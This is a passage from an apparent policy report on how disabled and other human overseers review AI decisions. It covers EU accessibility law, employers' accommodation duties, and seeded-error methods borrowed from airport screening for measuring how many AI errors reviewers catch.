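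Studies of disabled people overseeing AI in hospitals, welfare offices or control rooms seem to be missing, or at least very hard to find. Programming is an unusual job to generalise from because the work is mostly text and a mistake can usually be undone. Programmers can also often choose or adapt their tools, while a caseworker has to use whatever software the agency has bought.

In the closest thing to a control-room study, Peixoto and colleagues designed a prototype around an invented user, Caroline, a 45-year-old traffic manager with sight loss. She decides whether to accept an AI system's suggestions for traffic lights, speed limits and alternative routes. They developed the persona with the Canadian National Institute for the Blind, including people who have sight loss. The persona can help identify what a dashboard would need, but it cannot show how a real manager would cope at busy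 times.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, are among the few who treat accessibility as a condition of oversight. They argue that a varied group of reviewers can understand and intervene in a system only if its interface is accessible and in plain language. Their design automatically checks AI-written medication instructions and sends doubtful ones to a person before release. They base it on standards including WCAG 2.2, the international guidelines for accessible web content, and separate guidance on cognitive disabilities. They have not yet tested it with users.

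There is even less research on other disabilities. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) dealt mainly with blindness and low vision and called for work on other groups. The survey *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) also describes several studies that cover only visual disability. Alharbi and colleagues cite one relevant study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound-recognition system had raised a false alarm. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed themselves complained that apps for blind people tend to be designed without considering those who also have another disability, such as people who cannot type and who use a communication aid.

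The lack of evidence on cognitive and attention-related disabilities matters most for oversight because oversight depends heavily on attention. Chen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include people with cognitive impairments. People with traumatic brain injuries make more errors on the digit test, but that is very weak evidence of how they would manage with a log they could pause, or with one case on the screen at a time.

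## What does the law require for disabled overseers?

When a disabled person cannot use an oversight tool, both the provider and the employer have duties under EU law. The AI Act requires the provider to make at least some high-risk systems accessible to disabled people in general. Employment law requires the employer to adapt the job for the particular person who does it or applies for it. Lawyers and disability organisations disagree about how far the provider's duty extends, and the employer's duty has limits that matter a lot when the work is urgent.

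### Which systems have to be accessible?

Article 16(l) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that a high-risk system "complies with accessibility requirements in accordance with" two directives. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and mobile apps of public-sector bodies. The European Accessibility Act, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers a list of products and services, mostly for consumers, such as computers, phones, cash machines, e-books, online shops and consumer banking. A provider that breaches Article 16 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so it matters which systems Article 16(l) covers.

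On the narrow reading, Article 16(l) covers only systems that already fall under one of the directives. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, takes this view and gives self-service terminals, transport booking and consumer banking among its examples. On the broad reading, the directives supply the requirements and every high-risk system has to meet them. The difference is large for software that only staff use:

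| Screen the overseer uses | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A private employer's hiring dashboard | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A loan officer's screen at a bank | Probably not covered, though the customer's banking app is | Covered |
| A benefits caseworker's tool on a public body's intranet | Covered if the site dates from after September 2019 | Covered |
| The same caseworker's tool as a desktop program | Probably not covered | Covered |

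The broad reading comes mainly from people who work on accessibility. Noori (2025), in *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, writes that high-risk systems must be "accessible to everyone". Noori works for the European Disability Forum (EDF), a network of disabled people's organisations from across Europe. Swan (2026), in *Accessibility and the EU AI Act*, tells companies that build recruitment-screening tools to make them accessible. Another article from the same consultancy, TetraLogical's *Is your board getting AI accessibility governance right?* (2026), agrees. The charity AbilityNet also agrees in *5 reasons why the EU AI Act affects financial institutions’ digital accessibility*, but it drew on Noori's guide, so it adds little support. TetraLogical sells accessibility testing, and Hogan Lovells advises companies that would have to pay for it.

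The best evidence for the broad reading is Recital 80 of the EU AI Act, which calls for "universal design principles" and full access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", which plainly includes overseers. The recital also describes the accessibility requirements that providers should meet as "including" the two directives, which suggests that the duty goes further than the directives do. Another argument is that the narrow reading makes Article 16(l) largely redundant, because the systems it covers must be accessible anyway. On that reading, the article would still add the AI Act's fines, and it would bind the company that makes a public body's software, while the Web Accessibility Directive binds only the public body.

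The Accessibility Act can already serve as a source of requirements for other products. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022), a joint paper with eight other groups, points out that Article 24 of the Act provides for this. A product that meets the Act's requirements is presumed to satisfy accessibility duties in other EU laws, and the EU's rules on rail passengers' rights already refer to the Act.

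But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not add a duty to it. Complying "in accordance with" a directive would also naturally mean keeping to its list of what it covers. The wording therefore slightly favours the narrow reading.

No authority appears to have ruled on the question. The nearest official view concerns Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In guidelines on that article, the European Commission (2026) tells companies to check whether the two directives apply to them, and adds that Article 50 creates no accessibility requirements of its own. This seems to support the narrow reading, but it may not carry over to Article 16(l), because Article 50 refers to "applicable" accessibility requirements and Article 16(l) does not contain that word. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the duties of high-risk providers in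 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Even if they do appear, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 16(l) means.

EU procurement law also requires public authorities to take accessibility into account, except in justified cases, when they specify a purchase that people, including their own staff, will use. A benefits office may therefore have to ask for an accessible tool even if Article 16(l) does not bind the seller. The EU is revising these rules, and Felix (2026), in *Proposed Public Procurement rules give potential boost to disability rights*, expects the proposal to encourage more inclusive buying.

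### Colour, messages and interruptions

Companies generally show that they meet the two directives by following a European standard, EN 301 549. Its tests for web pages and most software come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which have three levels: A, AA and the strictest, AAA. A new version of the standard, V4.1.1, came out on 2 September 2026 and uses WCAG 2.2 at level AA, according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026). The Authority expects the Commission to cite it in the EU's Official Journal on 16 December. Until the Commission does, the 2021 version, based on WCAG 2.1, has legal effect.

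Following EN 301 549 is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the directives. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* lists software, websites and apps among the things the standard covers. A provider could therefore test a hiring dashboard against the standard today, whether or not Article 16(l) requires it.

One WCAG criterion forbids using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. A tool that shows each applicant's score only as a red, amber or green dot fails this criterion, but printing the colour's name beside the dot is enough to pass.

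Another criterion covers status messages, such as a note that a program is waiting or has found an error. The software must mark them so that a screen reader can announce them without the user having to look for them. An agent that silently waits for approval would fail. Screen-reader users of GitHub Copilot lost its "Action required" message among its progress reports. That message would probably still pass, because the criterion requires only that a screen reader can present the message, even if users can't pick it out.

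Another WCAG criterion requires that users be able to postpone or suppress interruptions, except in an emergency. This is close to the "AI timeouts" that some visually impaired programmers wanted. The criterion is at level AAA, so the European standard does not require it for web content.

The criteria on colour, status messages and time limits are the same in WCAG 2.1 and 2.2. Version 2.2 adds a minimum size for buttons and a rule against completely hiding the control that has keyboard focus, which could help someone trying to reach a stop button. For functions that its detailed rules miss, the European Union's Accessibility Act also lists broader criteria, such as use without hearing, with limited strength and "with limited cognition". The last could matter to overseers who find a crowded dashboard hard to follow, a problem that WCAG does little to address.

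Meeting the EN 301 549 standard takes some effort. The European Commission's *Accessibility statement* (2025) reported that the Commission's website for helping companies with the AI Act did not comply with it. A tool that does comply may still be slow to use with a screen reader.

### Time limits the software may keep

WCAG's criterion on time limits applies to limits set by the software. Users must be able to turn the limit off before they encounter it, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or extend it repeatedly, at least ten times, with a warning each time that gives them 20 seconds to respond. If a hiring tool closes a prompt after 30 seconds, an overseer who types slowly could lengthen that to five minutes.

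A time limit is exempt if it is a necessary part of a real-time event and no alternative is possible, if it is essential and extending it would invalidate the activity, or if it is longer than 20 hours. When a moving vehicle is three seconds from an obstacle, the person supervising it has three seconds to respond, and no screen setting can extend that time.

Some of the most urgent oversight does not need the exception, because the criterion does not apply to it. A sepsis alert may stay on the screen indefinitely while the patient gets worse, so the time limit comes from the illness. The criterion also does not apply when a manager tells staff to review 60 cases a day, because the pressure comes from the manager.

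The real-time exception applies only when there is no alternative to the time limit. There is an alternative if the system can hold a payment, keep an application open or bring a vehicle to a safe stop while it waits for an answer. A provider whose tool treats a minute's silence as approval would struggle to show that the one-minute limit was essential. The exceptions remove only the rule on time, so a live control screen still has to work from a keyboard and cannot rely on colour alone.

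### The employer's duty to one worker

Directive 2000/78/EC, the EU's 2000 law on equal treatment at work, requires employers to make changes to a job or workplace that let a disabled person do the work, unless the burden would be disproportionate. These changes are called reasonable accommodation, and the examples in the directive's recitals include adapting equipment, working hours and the distribution of tasks. For a blind reviewer in a benefits office, this could mean buying a screen reader, giving her time to learn the system, lowering her quota, or assigning a colleague the cases that depend on photographs. Whether the burden is disproportionate depends on the cost, the employer's size and resources, and any public funding available.

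A UN treaty, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, binds the EU as well as every member state, according to European Parliament Research's *Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021). The convention requires both accessibility and accommodation. According to the UN committee that monitors it, states owe accessibility to disabled people as a group, before any individual asks for it, while an employer owes accommodation to a particular person once that person needs it.

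For oversight software, the main difference is who can change the product. An employer usually cannot rewrite a tool it has bought, and TetraLogical observes that most organisations buy more AI than they build. Suppose a provider spends €60,000 on an accessible review screen and sells the tool to 300 employers, which works out at €200 each. Otherwise, a small firm that later hires a blind reviewer might have to pay €20,000 for a special version, if the provider agrees to make one. The firm could reasonably argue that this cost was disproportionate.

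The accommodation is then likely to be a workaround, such as a colleague who reads the screen aloud. The colleague would have to choose what to read first and what to skip, so the blind reviewer's check would depend on the colleague's attention. Workarounds can also stop working. TetraLogical warns that suppliers release new versions without notice, so a tool that was accessible when staff started using it may be inaccessible six months later.

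Disabled overseers may still need accommodation when their tools are designed to be accessible. Two disabled people may need opposite settings, and no version of WCAG covers longer breaks or smaller caseloads, which an employer can provide. An employer can also meet its duty by moving the person to different work. In a 2022 case about a Belgian railway trainee who could no longer work on the tracks after getting a pacemaker, the Court of Justice held that accommodation can include a transfer to a vacant post that the person is able to do. A transfer keeps an overseer employed but does not make the oversight tool accessible.

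The Americans with Disabilities Act similarly requires employers with at least 15 staff to provide reasonable accommodation unless it causes "undue hardship". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act at work, says in guidance that employers do not have to lower a production standard they apply to everyone, although they may have to help a disabled worker meet it. An American employer might therefore have to fix the reviewer's screen but could keep her quota of 60 cases. She would have a better argument against the quota in the EU, because the directive's examples of accommodation include changing how tasks are distributed.

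Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act is closer to the broad reading of Article 16(l). It requires federal agencies to use technology that is accessible to their own employees as well as the public, unless this would be an undue burden. It therefore clearly covers internal dashboards. But it doesn't cover private employers, and its rules still rely on WCAG 2.0, which dates from 2008 and has no criterion on status messages.

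### When is sight, hearing or speed part of the job?

Employers do not have to appoint someone who cannot do the essential parts of a job even with reasonable accommodation. Under Article 4 of Directive 2000/78/EC, they may also require a characteristic connected with disability, such as good eyesight, if it is a "genuine and determining" requirement of the work, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. It is hard to tell whether a characteristic is necessary for the work itself or only for using the current equipment.

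Public authorities have written such requirements into medical rules for transport workers. EU rules require airline pilots to have vision of at least 6/9 in each eye and 6/6 with both, but they may wear glasses or contact lenses. Train drivers must have normal colour vision and hear well enough to follow a telephone conversation, warning tones and radio messages. EU rules have also required air traffic controllers to have normal colour vision.

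Some vision requirements come from the task and others from the equipment. A train driver has to see a person on the track, and changing the display would not remove that need. Drivers have to tell red from green because railways chose coloured signals. The case for that requirement is weaker on a line where the cab shows the permitted speed as a number. Controllers need colour vision partly because their screens use colour codes.

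American aviation rules partly allow for this distinction. The Federal Aviation Administration developed a practical test that uses the colours on real air-traffic displays, for would-be controllers who fail an ordinary colour-vision test. It also certifies deaf pilots for flights that do not require a radio.

The Court of Justice looked for a similar distinction in a 2021 case about a guard whom an Estonian prison had dismissed because his hearing was below a legal minimum. His duties included monitoring surveillance equipment and responding to alarms, which resembles what many overseers of AI do. The rules let guards wear glasses for the eyesight test but not hearing aids for the hearing test, and nobody could consider whether he could do the job with one. The Court accepted that safety can justify a hearing requirement, but ruled that EU law did not allow an absolute bar of this kind.

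However, safety can sometimes justify excluding someone because of an impairment. In 2014 the Court upheld a minimum eyesight standard for lorry drivers that excluded a man with very poor vision in one eye, although he saw well with both eyes open. Lorries can kill other people, and the Court gave lawmakers considerable freedom to decide how much risk to accept.

AI overseers have no general medical standard of this sort, so employers largely decide for themselves what the job requires. They could start with what the overseer needs to find out and how soon. If the information exists only in a picture or a sound, and a description would lose what matters, the job requires sight or hearing. This is true of mammograms but not of hiring scores. Heat maps are harder to classify. The software has the numbers behind them, but a description such as "upper left lung" may leave out the detail that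 would have shown the system was wrong.

Speed can be a genuine requirement too. A screen reader speaking at 180 words a minute takes four seconds to read a 12-word warning, and even an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had at most four seconds to react. In a different job with the same deadline, faster speech or a distinctive vibration might save enough time, but an employer could fairly ask for evidence that either works before relying on it in an emergency. The employer would have trouble defending a demand for quick reactions if it had never checked whether its current overseers react in time.

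### Accessibility in the draft oversight standard

The contents list that DIN published for prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, has no heading on accessibility. The text could still cover it, perhaps in the clauses on interpreting outputs or on intervention functions. Other standards may cover it too. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, includes "explicit considerations of the needs for vulnerable people", according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. That phrase may refer more to the people a system affects than to those who oversee it.

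The gap also has a legal explanation. For providers of high-risk systems, following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Articles 8 to 15, which include the article on oversight. The drafters therefore did not have to cover Article 16(l). But Article 14 requires an interface through which people can oversee the system effectively, and some of those people will be disabled. If the final text has nothing on accessibility, a provider could follow the oversight standard in full and still sell a tool that a blind caseworker cannot use.

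### What the European Disability Forum wants

The Forum has asked for more than Article 16(l) requires on either reading. In the 2022 paper, it and its partners wanted accessibility requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk level, and for the organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. As one example, they said that a disabled passenger could be in great danger if the interface for overseeing a self-driving car is not accessible.

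A year later the European Parliament adopted a position that required accessibility only for high-risk systems. The European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act* called this a missed chance, because a system that lawmakers class as low-risk can become high-risk for someone who cannot operate it. The coding agents whose approval dialogs shut out some disabled programmers are an example. They are not normally classed as high-risk, so neither reading of Article 16(l) would cover them. Covering every system would also add costs for the makers of many harmless products, which is presumably one reason lawmakers limited the requirement to high-risk systems.

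The European Disability Forum has since concentrated on enforcement. Noori's guide urges disability organisations to watch which high-risk systems their countries use, press developers to follow the European accessibility standards, and report suspected misconduct to the authorities that supervise the market. The Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) repeats that AI systems must be "inclusive, accessible, and non-discriminatory".

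The request for duties on organisations that use AI failed. Article 26 of the AI Act does not mention accessibility, so an employer that buys an inaccessible oversight tool breaks no express rule there. A disabled employee who cannot use the tool would have to rely on the right to reasonable accommodation.

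## What makes oversight work better, and how can it be tested?

A reviewer with an accessible screen, a reasonable quota and good training can still approve wrong outputs without her or her employer finding out. Most remedies take up reviewing time, which the organisation bought the AI system to save, so an employer needs to know how much each one helps and how to check that it is working.

### Judging before the AI does

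An overseer can read the case and record a provisional decision before seeing the system's output. The overseer then starts from their own judgment rather than from that output, and any disagreement is on record.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether people judge legal cases better if they decide before seeing an AI assessment. Participants gave a verdict based on witness testimony, either before or after they saw the assessment. When the assessment was wrong, those who had judged first came closer to the verdict that the testimony supported. When the assessment was right, seeing it first appeared to help in a small experiment, but a larger one found no significant difference.

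*Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may therefore make people rely less on the AI even when its advice is good.

The radiologists took no longer this way, probably because they had to examine the image anyway. In the earlier staffing example, where the tool saves reading time, judging first would put the employer back to 16 reviewers. A cheaper option is to have reviewers judge first in only a sample of cases. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data-protection authority (AP) suggests having staff make several decisions before the algorithm does and comparing the results. That was a consultation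 draft, and the authority had issued its guidelines by the end of July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

### A second reviewer

The AI Act requires a second person in one situation, when an organisation uses remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

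A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 4 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and always agrees, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Real pairs probably fall in between, because both reviewers compare the same two photographs knowing that the same system has matched them. Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 90 per cent of correct matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 81 per cent.

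Cancer screening uses a different rule because missing a tumour is worse than an unnecessary check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how two radiologists at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia view each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. Experiments on pairs have had mixed results. Chen and Howe cite a baggage-search experiment in which both people tended to miss the same items. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. A second reader roughly doubles the work, so most organisations could use one only for their most serious decisions.

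### Caseloads, breaks and practice without AI

A cap on caseloads gives overseers time to look for reasons to disagree. The argument for a cap relies on staffing arithmetic and examples such as Cigna's, because there seem to be no trials that vary overseers' caseloads and count the errors they catch. According to AP, no single amount of time suits every decision. It recommends measuring how long staff need in a test phase before the system goes live.

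The EU limits how long screeners can screen baggage continuously, but it lets them change tasks instead of resting, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). *Why stop after 20 minutes?* compared screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated task with others who worked for 60 minutes straight. Neither group's performance fell, but those who took breaks felt less distress. Reducing distress is a good reason to give people breaks, especially content moderators who view disturbing material, but employers should not expect breaks to raise detection within the first hour.

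Rotation loses less working time than rest, because the person does other useful work in the meantime. Airports commonly move screeners between the X-ray screen and other positions at the checkpoint, but the airport studies do not separate the effect of rotation from that of other factors. A small benefits office may also have no other task to rotate people to.

Regular work without AI is meant to maintain skills, and it also shows an employer what its staff can do unaided. But it may not be enough to maintain performance. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection still appeared to fall. The patients examined without AI also missed out on the tool's help, which practice on old cases would avoid. For systems that select people for investigation, AP suggests adding some randomly chosen people to the list. Staff could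 then no longer assume that everyone on it was suspicious, though some people would face an extra check only because they were picked at random.

### Better screens

An interface that offers the same information as text, sound and a searchable table lets more people oversee AI, but there is much less evidence that it helps them catch errors. Jerry and colleagues have not tested their accessible design with users. In the closest experiment, blind participants flagged more unreliable claims after receiving several AI descriptions of an image, but the added descriptions changed the information as well as its form.

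Redesigns for sighted users have had modest results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

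Oversight could get worse if overseers become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence level helped them rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference.

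An employer therefore has to test a screen by giving staff some errors to find, because asking them how sure they feel won't show whether it works.

### How airports seed errors

Airports have done this for about two decades, using threat image projection. The software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The software also tells screeners when they have missed a fictional item. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of these items, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

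These seeded errors may keep attention up by making rare targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for particular letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the students found 68 per cent of the rare targets normally and 76 per cent when the researchers mixed in extra targets with feedback. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, but did not search more thoroughly.

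A serious limit of this method is that adding targets of one kind doesn't necessarily help people find another kind. In another experiment, every extra target was the same letter, and students became no better at finding the other letter. A benefits office that plants only arithmetical mistakes might get overseers who are good at spotting those but no better at noticing that the system ignored a medical report.

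Too many seeded errors can also make people over-suspicious. Chen and Howe tested whether seeded images could replace the second reader in breast screening without adding work. Each participant viewed half as many test images and spent the rest of the time on images that always contained a target, so 44 per cent of all images had one. Participants found more simulated tumours, but in the more realistic of two experiments their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent. They had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. Most were students with no training in mammography, but the researchers saw no reason to expect better results from radiologists and advised against a clinical trial.

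Seeded errors have a better record as a way to measure performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. Screeners who found more fictional items also did better in the covert tests, but on average screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. The scores are useful for comparing screeners or following changes over time, but they overstate how many real threats an airport would stop.

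### Seeding errors in AI decisions

A supervisor in a benefits office could use the method by taking a closed case with a known right answer, changing the system's recommendation to a wrong one and putting the case in a caseworker's queue. The software would record what the caseworker did, tell her it was a test, and remove the case before any letter or payment went out. AP calls this "mystery shopping", and the ICO's *Human review* lists a similar exercise as an option. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked in much the same way.

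Planting test cases adds fairly little work. If an employer with 600 applications a day added 2 per cent more cases with planted errors, its reviewers would have 12 more to read, which would take 72 minutes at six minutes each. Preparing convincing errors would also take time, but the total would be far less than the time needed for a second person to review every case.

Distrust is a more serious objection. AP warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question the algorithm openly, which would defeat the purpose. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied knew the system tested them. An employer could likewise announce that it seeds errors without revealing which cases contain them. Staff would probably accept this more readily if the employer responded to a low score by first checking the workload and the software. An employer that punishes only missed errors encourages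 staff to object to everything, so it should also count how often they reject correct outputs. The airport's data did not allow this, because the system recorded only totals for the real bags that screeners rejected, many of them for harmless reasons such as too much liquid.

A test can also be easier than the real task. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners images from a system in daily use. About one in six images looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Realistic versions would have raised the share of missed items only slightly, from 11.7 to about 12.8 per cent. Simple bags had a larger effect. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left them out, and a real attacker would presumably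 choose a cluttered bag.

The same thing could easily happen with AI decisions. An outstanding applicant whom the tool has marked red is an easy test case, like a simple bag, but a tool that takes a few points off everyone who writes in a second language may never produce a decision that looks wrong. Past mistakes by the same system make more realistic test cases than invented ones, although they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Organisations also need to replace their test cases. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, and they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images.

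*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no fake cases. A company would record which AI outputs people had reviewed, the defects found later, their severity and how long they took to find. This works for software, where bugs often surface eventually. It would work badly for insurance denials if, as Cigna estimated, only 5 per cent of patients appeal.

### Why the override rate proves little

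Many organisations already record how often staff override the system, and it is tempting to use that figure as the test. The rate mixes together three things:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs the overseer overrides by mistake. The table shows two offices that each review 10,000 outputs and never override a correct one.

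| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Share caught | 20% | 100% |
| Overrides | 20 (0.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 0 |

Both offices have an override rate of 0.2 per cent, but one misses four in five errors and the other misses none. A third office could have the same rate by overriding 20 correct outputs and catching no errors. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because the staff may have improved or the system may have got worse.

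Seeded errors would show the difference between the offices, because staff in Office A would catch about a fifth of them and staff in Office B nearly all. They can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors the system itself made. If staff catch 20 per cent of seeded errors and correctly override 20 real outputs, the system probably made about 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 errors. The true number is higher if the seeded errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

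Auditing the outputs that staff accepted would also distinguish the two offices. Carefully rechecking 1,000 accepted outputs from each office would reveal about eight errors in Office A and none in Office B. Override records are still useful when they include reasons, which the ICO expects organisations to log. The AP treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

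Suppose an employer wants to know whether an overseer catches about half of the system's errors or about 80 per cent. It plants a number of errors and sets a pass mark between the two rates. Chance can still produce the wrong answer, since someone who catches half on average will sometimes pass by luck. The binomial distribution, which also describes repeated coin tosses, gives the risk of a wrong answer.

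| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% overseer passes | Chance that an 80% overseer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 3% |

About 30 test errors are enough to keep both risks at or below 5 per cent. An overseer who handles 60 cases a day, with 2 per cent more added as tests, would see that many in 25 working days. Thirty is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the errors are equally difficult and that the overseer's performance stays the same throughout. A test of this size also gives only a rough estimate of an individual's catch rate. Someone who catches 24 out of 30 could plausibly have a true rate between about 61 and 92 per cent. Comparing two groups or two versions of a screen takes around 40 errors on each side for a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

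Airports need more results per person, because most screeners differ by much less than 30 points and fictional items vary greatly in difficulty. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups, required an average of 125 fictional items per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, which required 214 items, and 0.9 required 481. An employer with 30 results per person can therefore identify someone who misses half of the errors but has no sound basis for ranking the rest of the staff.

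### The 2026 checklist

Many of these remedies appear in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, and it is not a test of legal compliance. It covers far more of the overseer's working conditions than Article 14 does. The table compares some of its main items with the evidence.

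| The checklist asks for | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular seeded anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | Good as a measurement at airports; some laboratory support for better detection |
| Independent checks by more than one person on high-stakes decisions | Mixed |
| Confidence scores beside outputs | Some experimental support |
| Training that includes known failures and automation bias | Some support for practice on failures, little for awareness alone |
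| "Cool-down" periods after demanding decisions | Less distress in one study of breaks, but no better detection within an hour |
| A maximum workload per shift | Plausible; no direct trial |
| No other tasks during oversight, and rotation between tasks | Plausible; effects not isolated |
| Periodic tests of decisions made without the system | Useful for measuring skill; unproven as a way to keep it |
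| Usability and accessibility tests with representative operators | Well-documented barriers; effect on error detection untested |
| Average reaction time | A measurement, which improves nothing unless someone acts on it |

A remedy may be worth adopting even if there is little evidence for it. No trial is needed to show that a caseworker must be able to read her screen, or that 1.2 seconds is too short to examine a medical claim. But when the evidence is thin, an organisation should measure the remedy's effect on its own staff before relying on it to justify a riskier system.

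The checklist also leaves the difficult numbers to the organisation. An office could set its maximum workload at 500 cases per shift and still tick the box. The main figure in the checklist, a sample of 10 per cent of decision logs for audit, is only an example. The checklist lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, but alongside the error detection rate, which avoids the problem of the two offices. In another item, the EDPS wants screens to hide sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. This protects privacy, but a caseworker who cannot see applicants' ethnicity is less likely to notice that the system treats one group worse. Someone else would have to check for that across many decisions.

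The EDPS warns that a system has a design fault if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and that the institution should not put it into use until the fault is fixed. This warning applies to every remedy in this section.

### Whose performance does the test measure?

A provider that wants to show that people can oversee its product will probably test it on a few experienced, willing people. Their results may reveal little about how others would do, since experience made a large difference in the mammography experiment. Research has a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which leaves a gap between the research and how people oversee AI at work.

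A small sample can easily leave out disabled staff. Suppose an agency has 200 reviewers, ten of whom use screen readers. If it tests five reviewers at random, there is a 77 per cent chance that none of the ten will be included. Testing everyone would not solve the problem if the agency looked only at the average. If 190 reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and the other ten catch 40 per cent because the software hides part of the record from them, the overall rate is 78 per cent. That looks fine, but errors in the cases of claimants assigned to those ten are half as likely to be caught.

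Average reaction times have the same flaw. If nine overseers respond to an alarm in two seconds and the tenth takes seven, the average is 2.5 seconds. A machine that allows three seconds for a response would pass a test based on the average, even though the tenth overseer would respond too late. The agency would do better to record the slowest responses and find out what caused them.

An employer can also have too little routine data on some of its staff. By the last six months of Buser and colleagues' study, a quarter of the screeners had seen fewer than 100 fictional items. The airport attributed the growing number of screeners with very few items to people who worked part-time in other areas or on other equipment. Reduced hours are a common accommodation for disability, so an employer that waits for results to build up may know least about some of its disabled staff.

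The EDPS's request for "representative operators" therefore means deliberately including people who use a screen reader, magnification, voice control or captions, along with newer and part-time staff. The seeded errors need the same care, because if an error appears only in a heat map and a blind reviewer misses it, the interface is at fault and the test hasn't measured her judgement. Employers also have to protect people's privacy, because in an office with two screen-reader users, a separate score for that group would identify both of them.

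An employer can investigate the cause of a low score by changing one condition and testing again with different errors of similar difficulty. Suppose a blind reviewer catches 12 of 30 errors under the normal quota and 25 of 30 with as much time as she needs. The likely cause is then the quota, or slow software that makes it hard to meet. If she still catches only 12 with the extra time, the employer should next check whether her screen reader is getting all the information, and then whether she needs more training.

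## Should the law rely on individual overseers?

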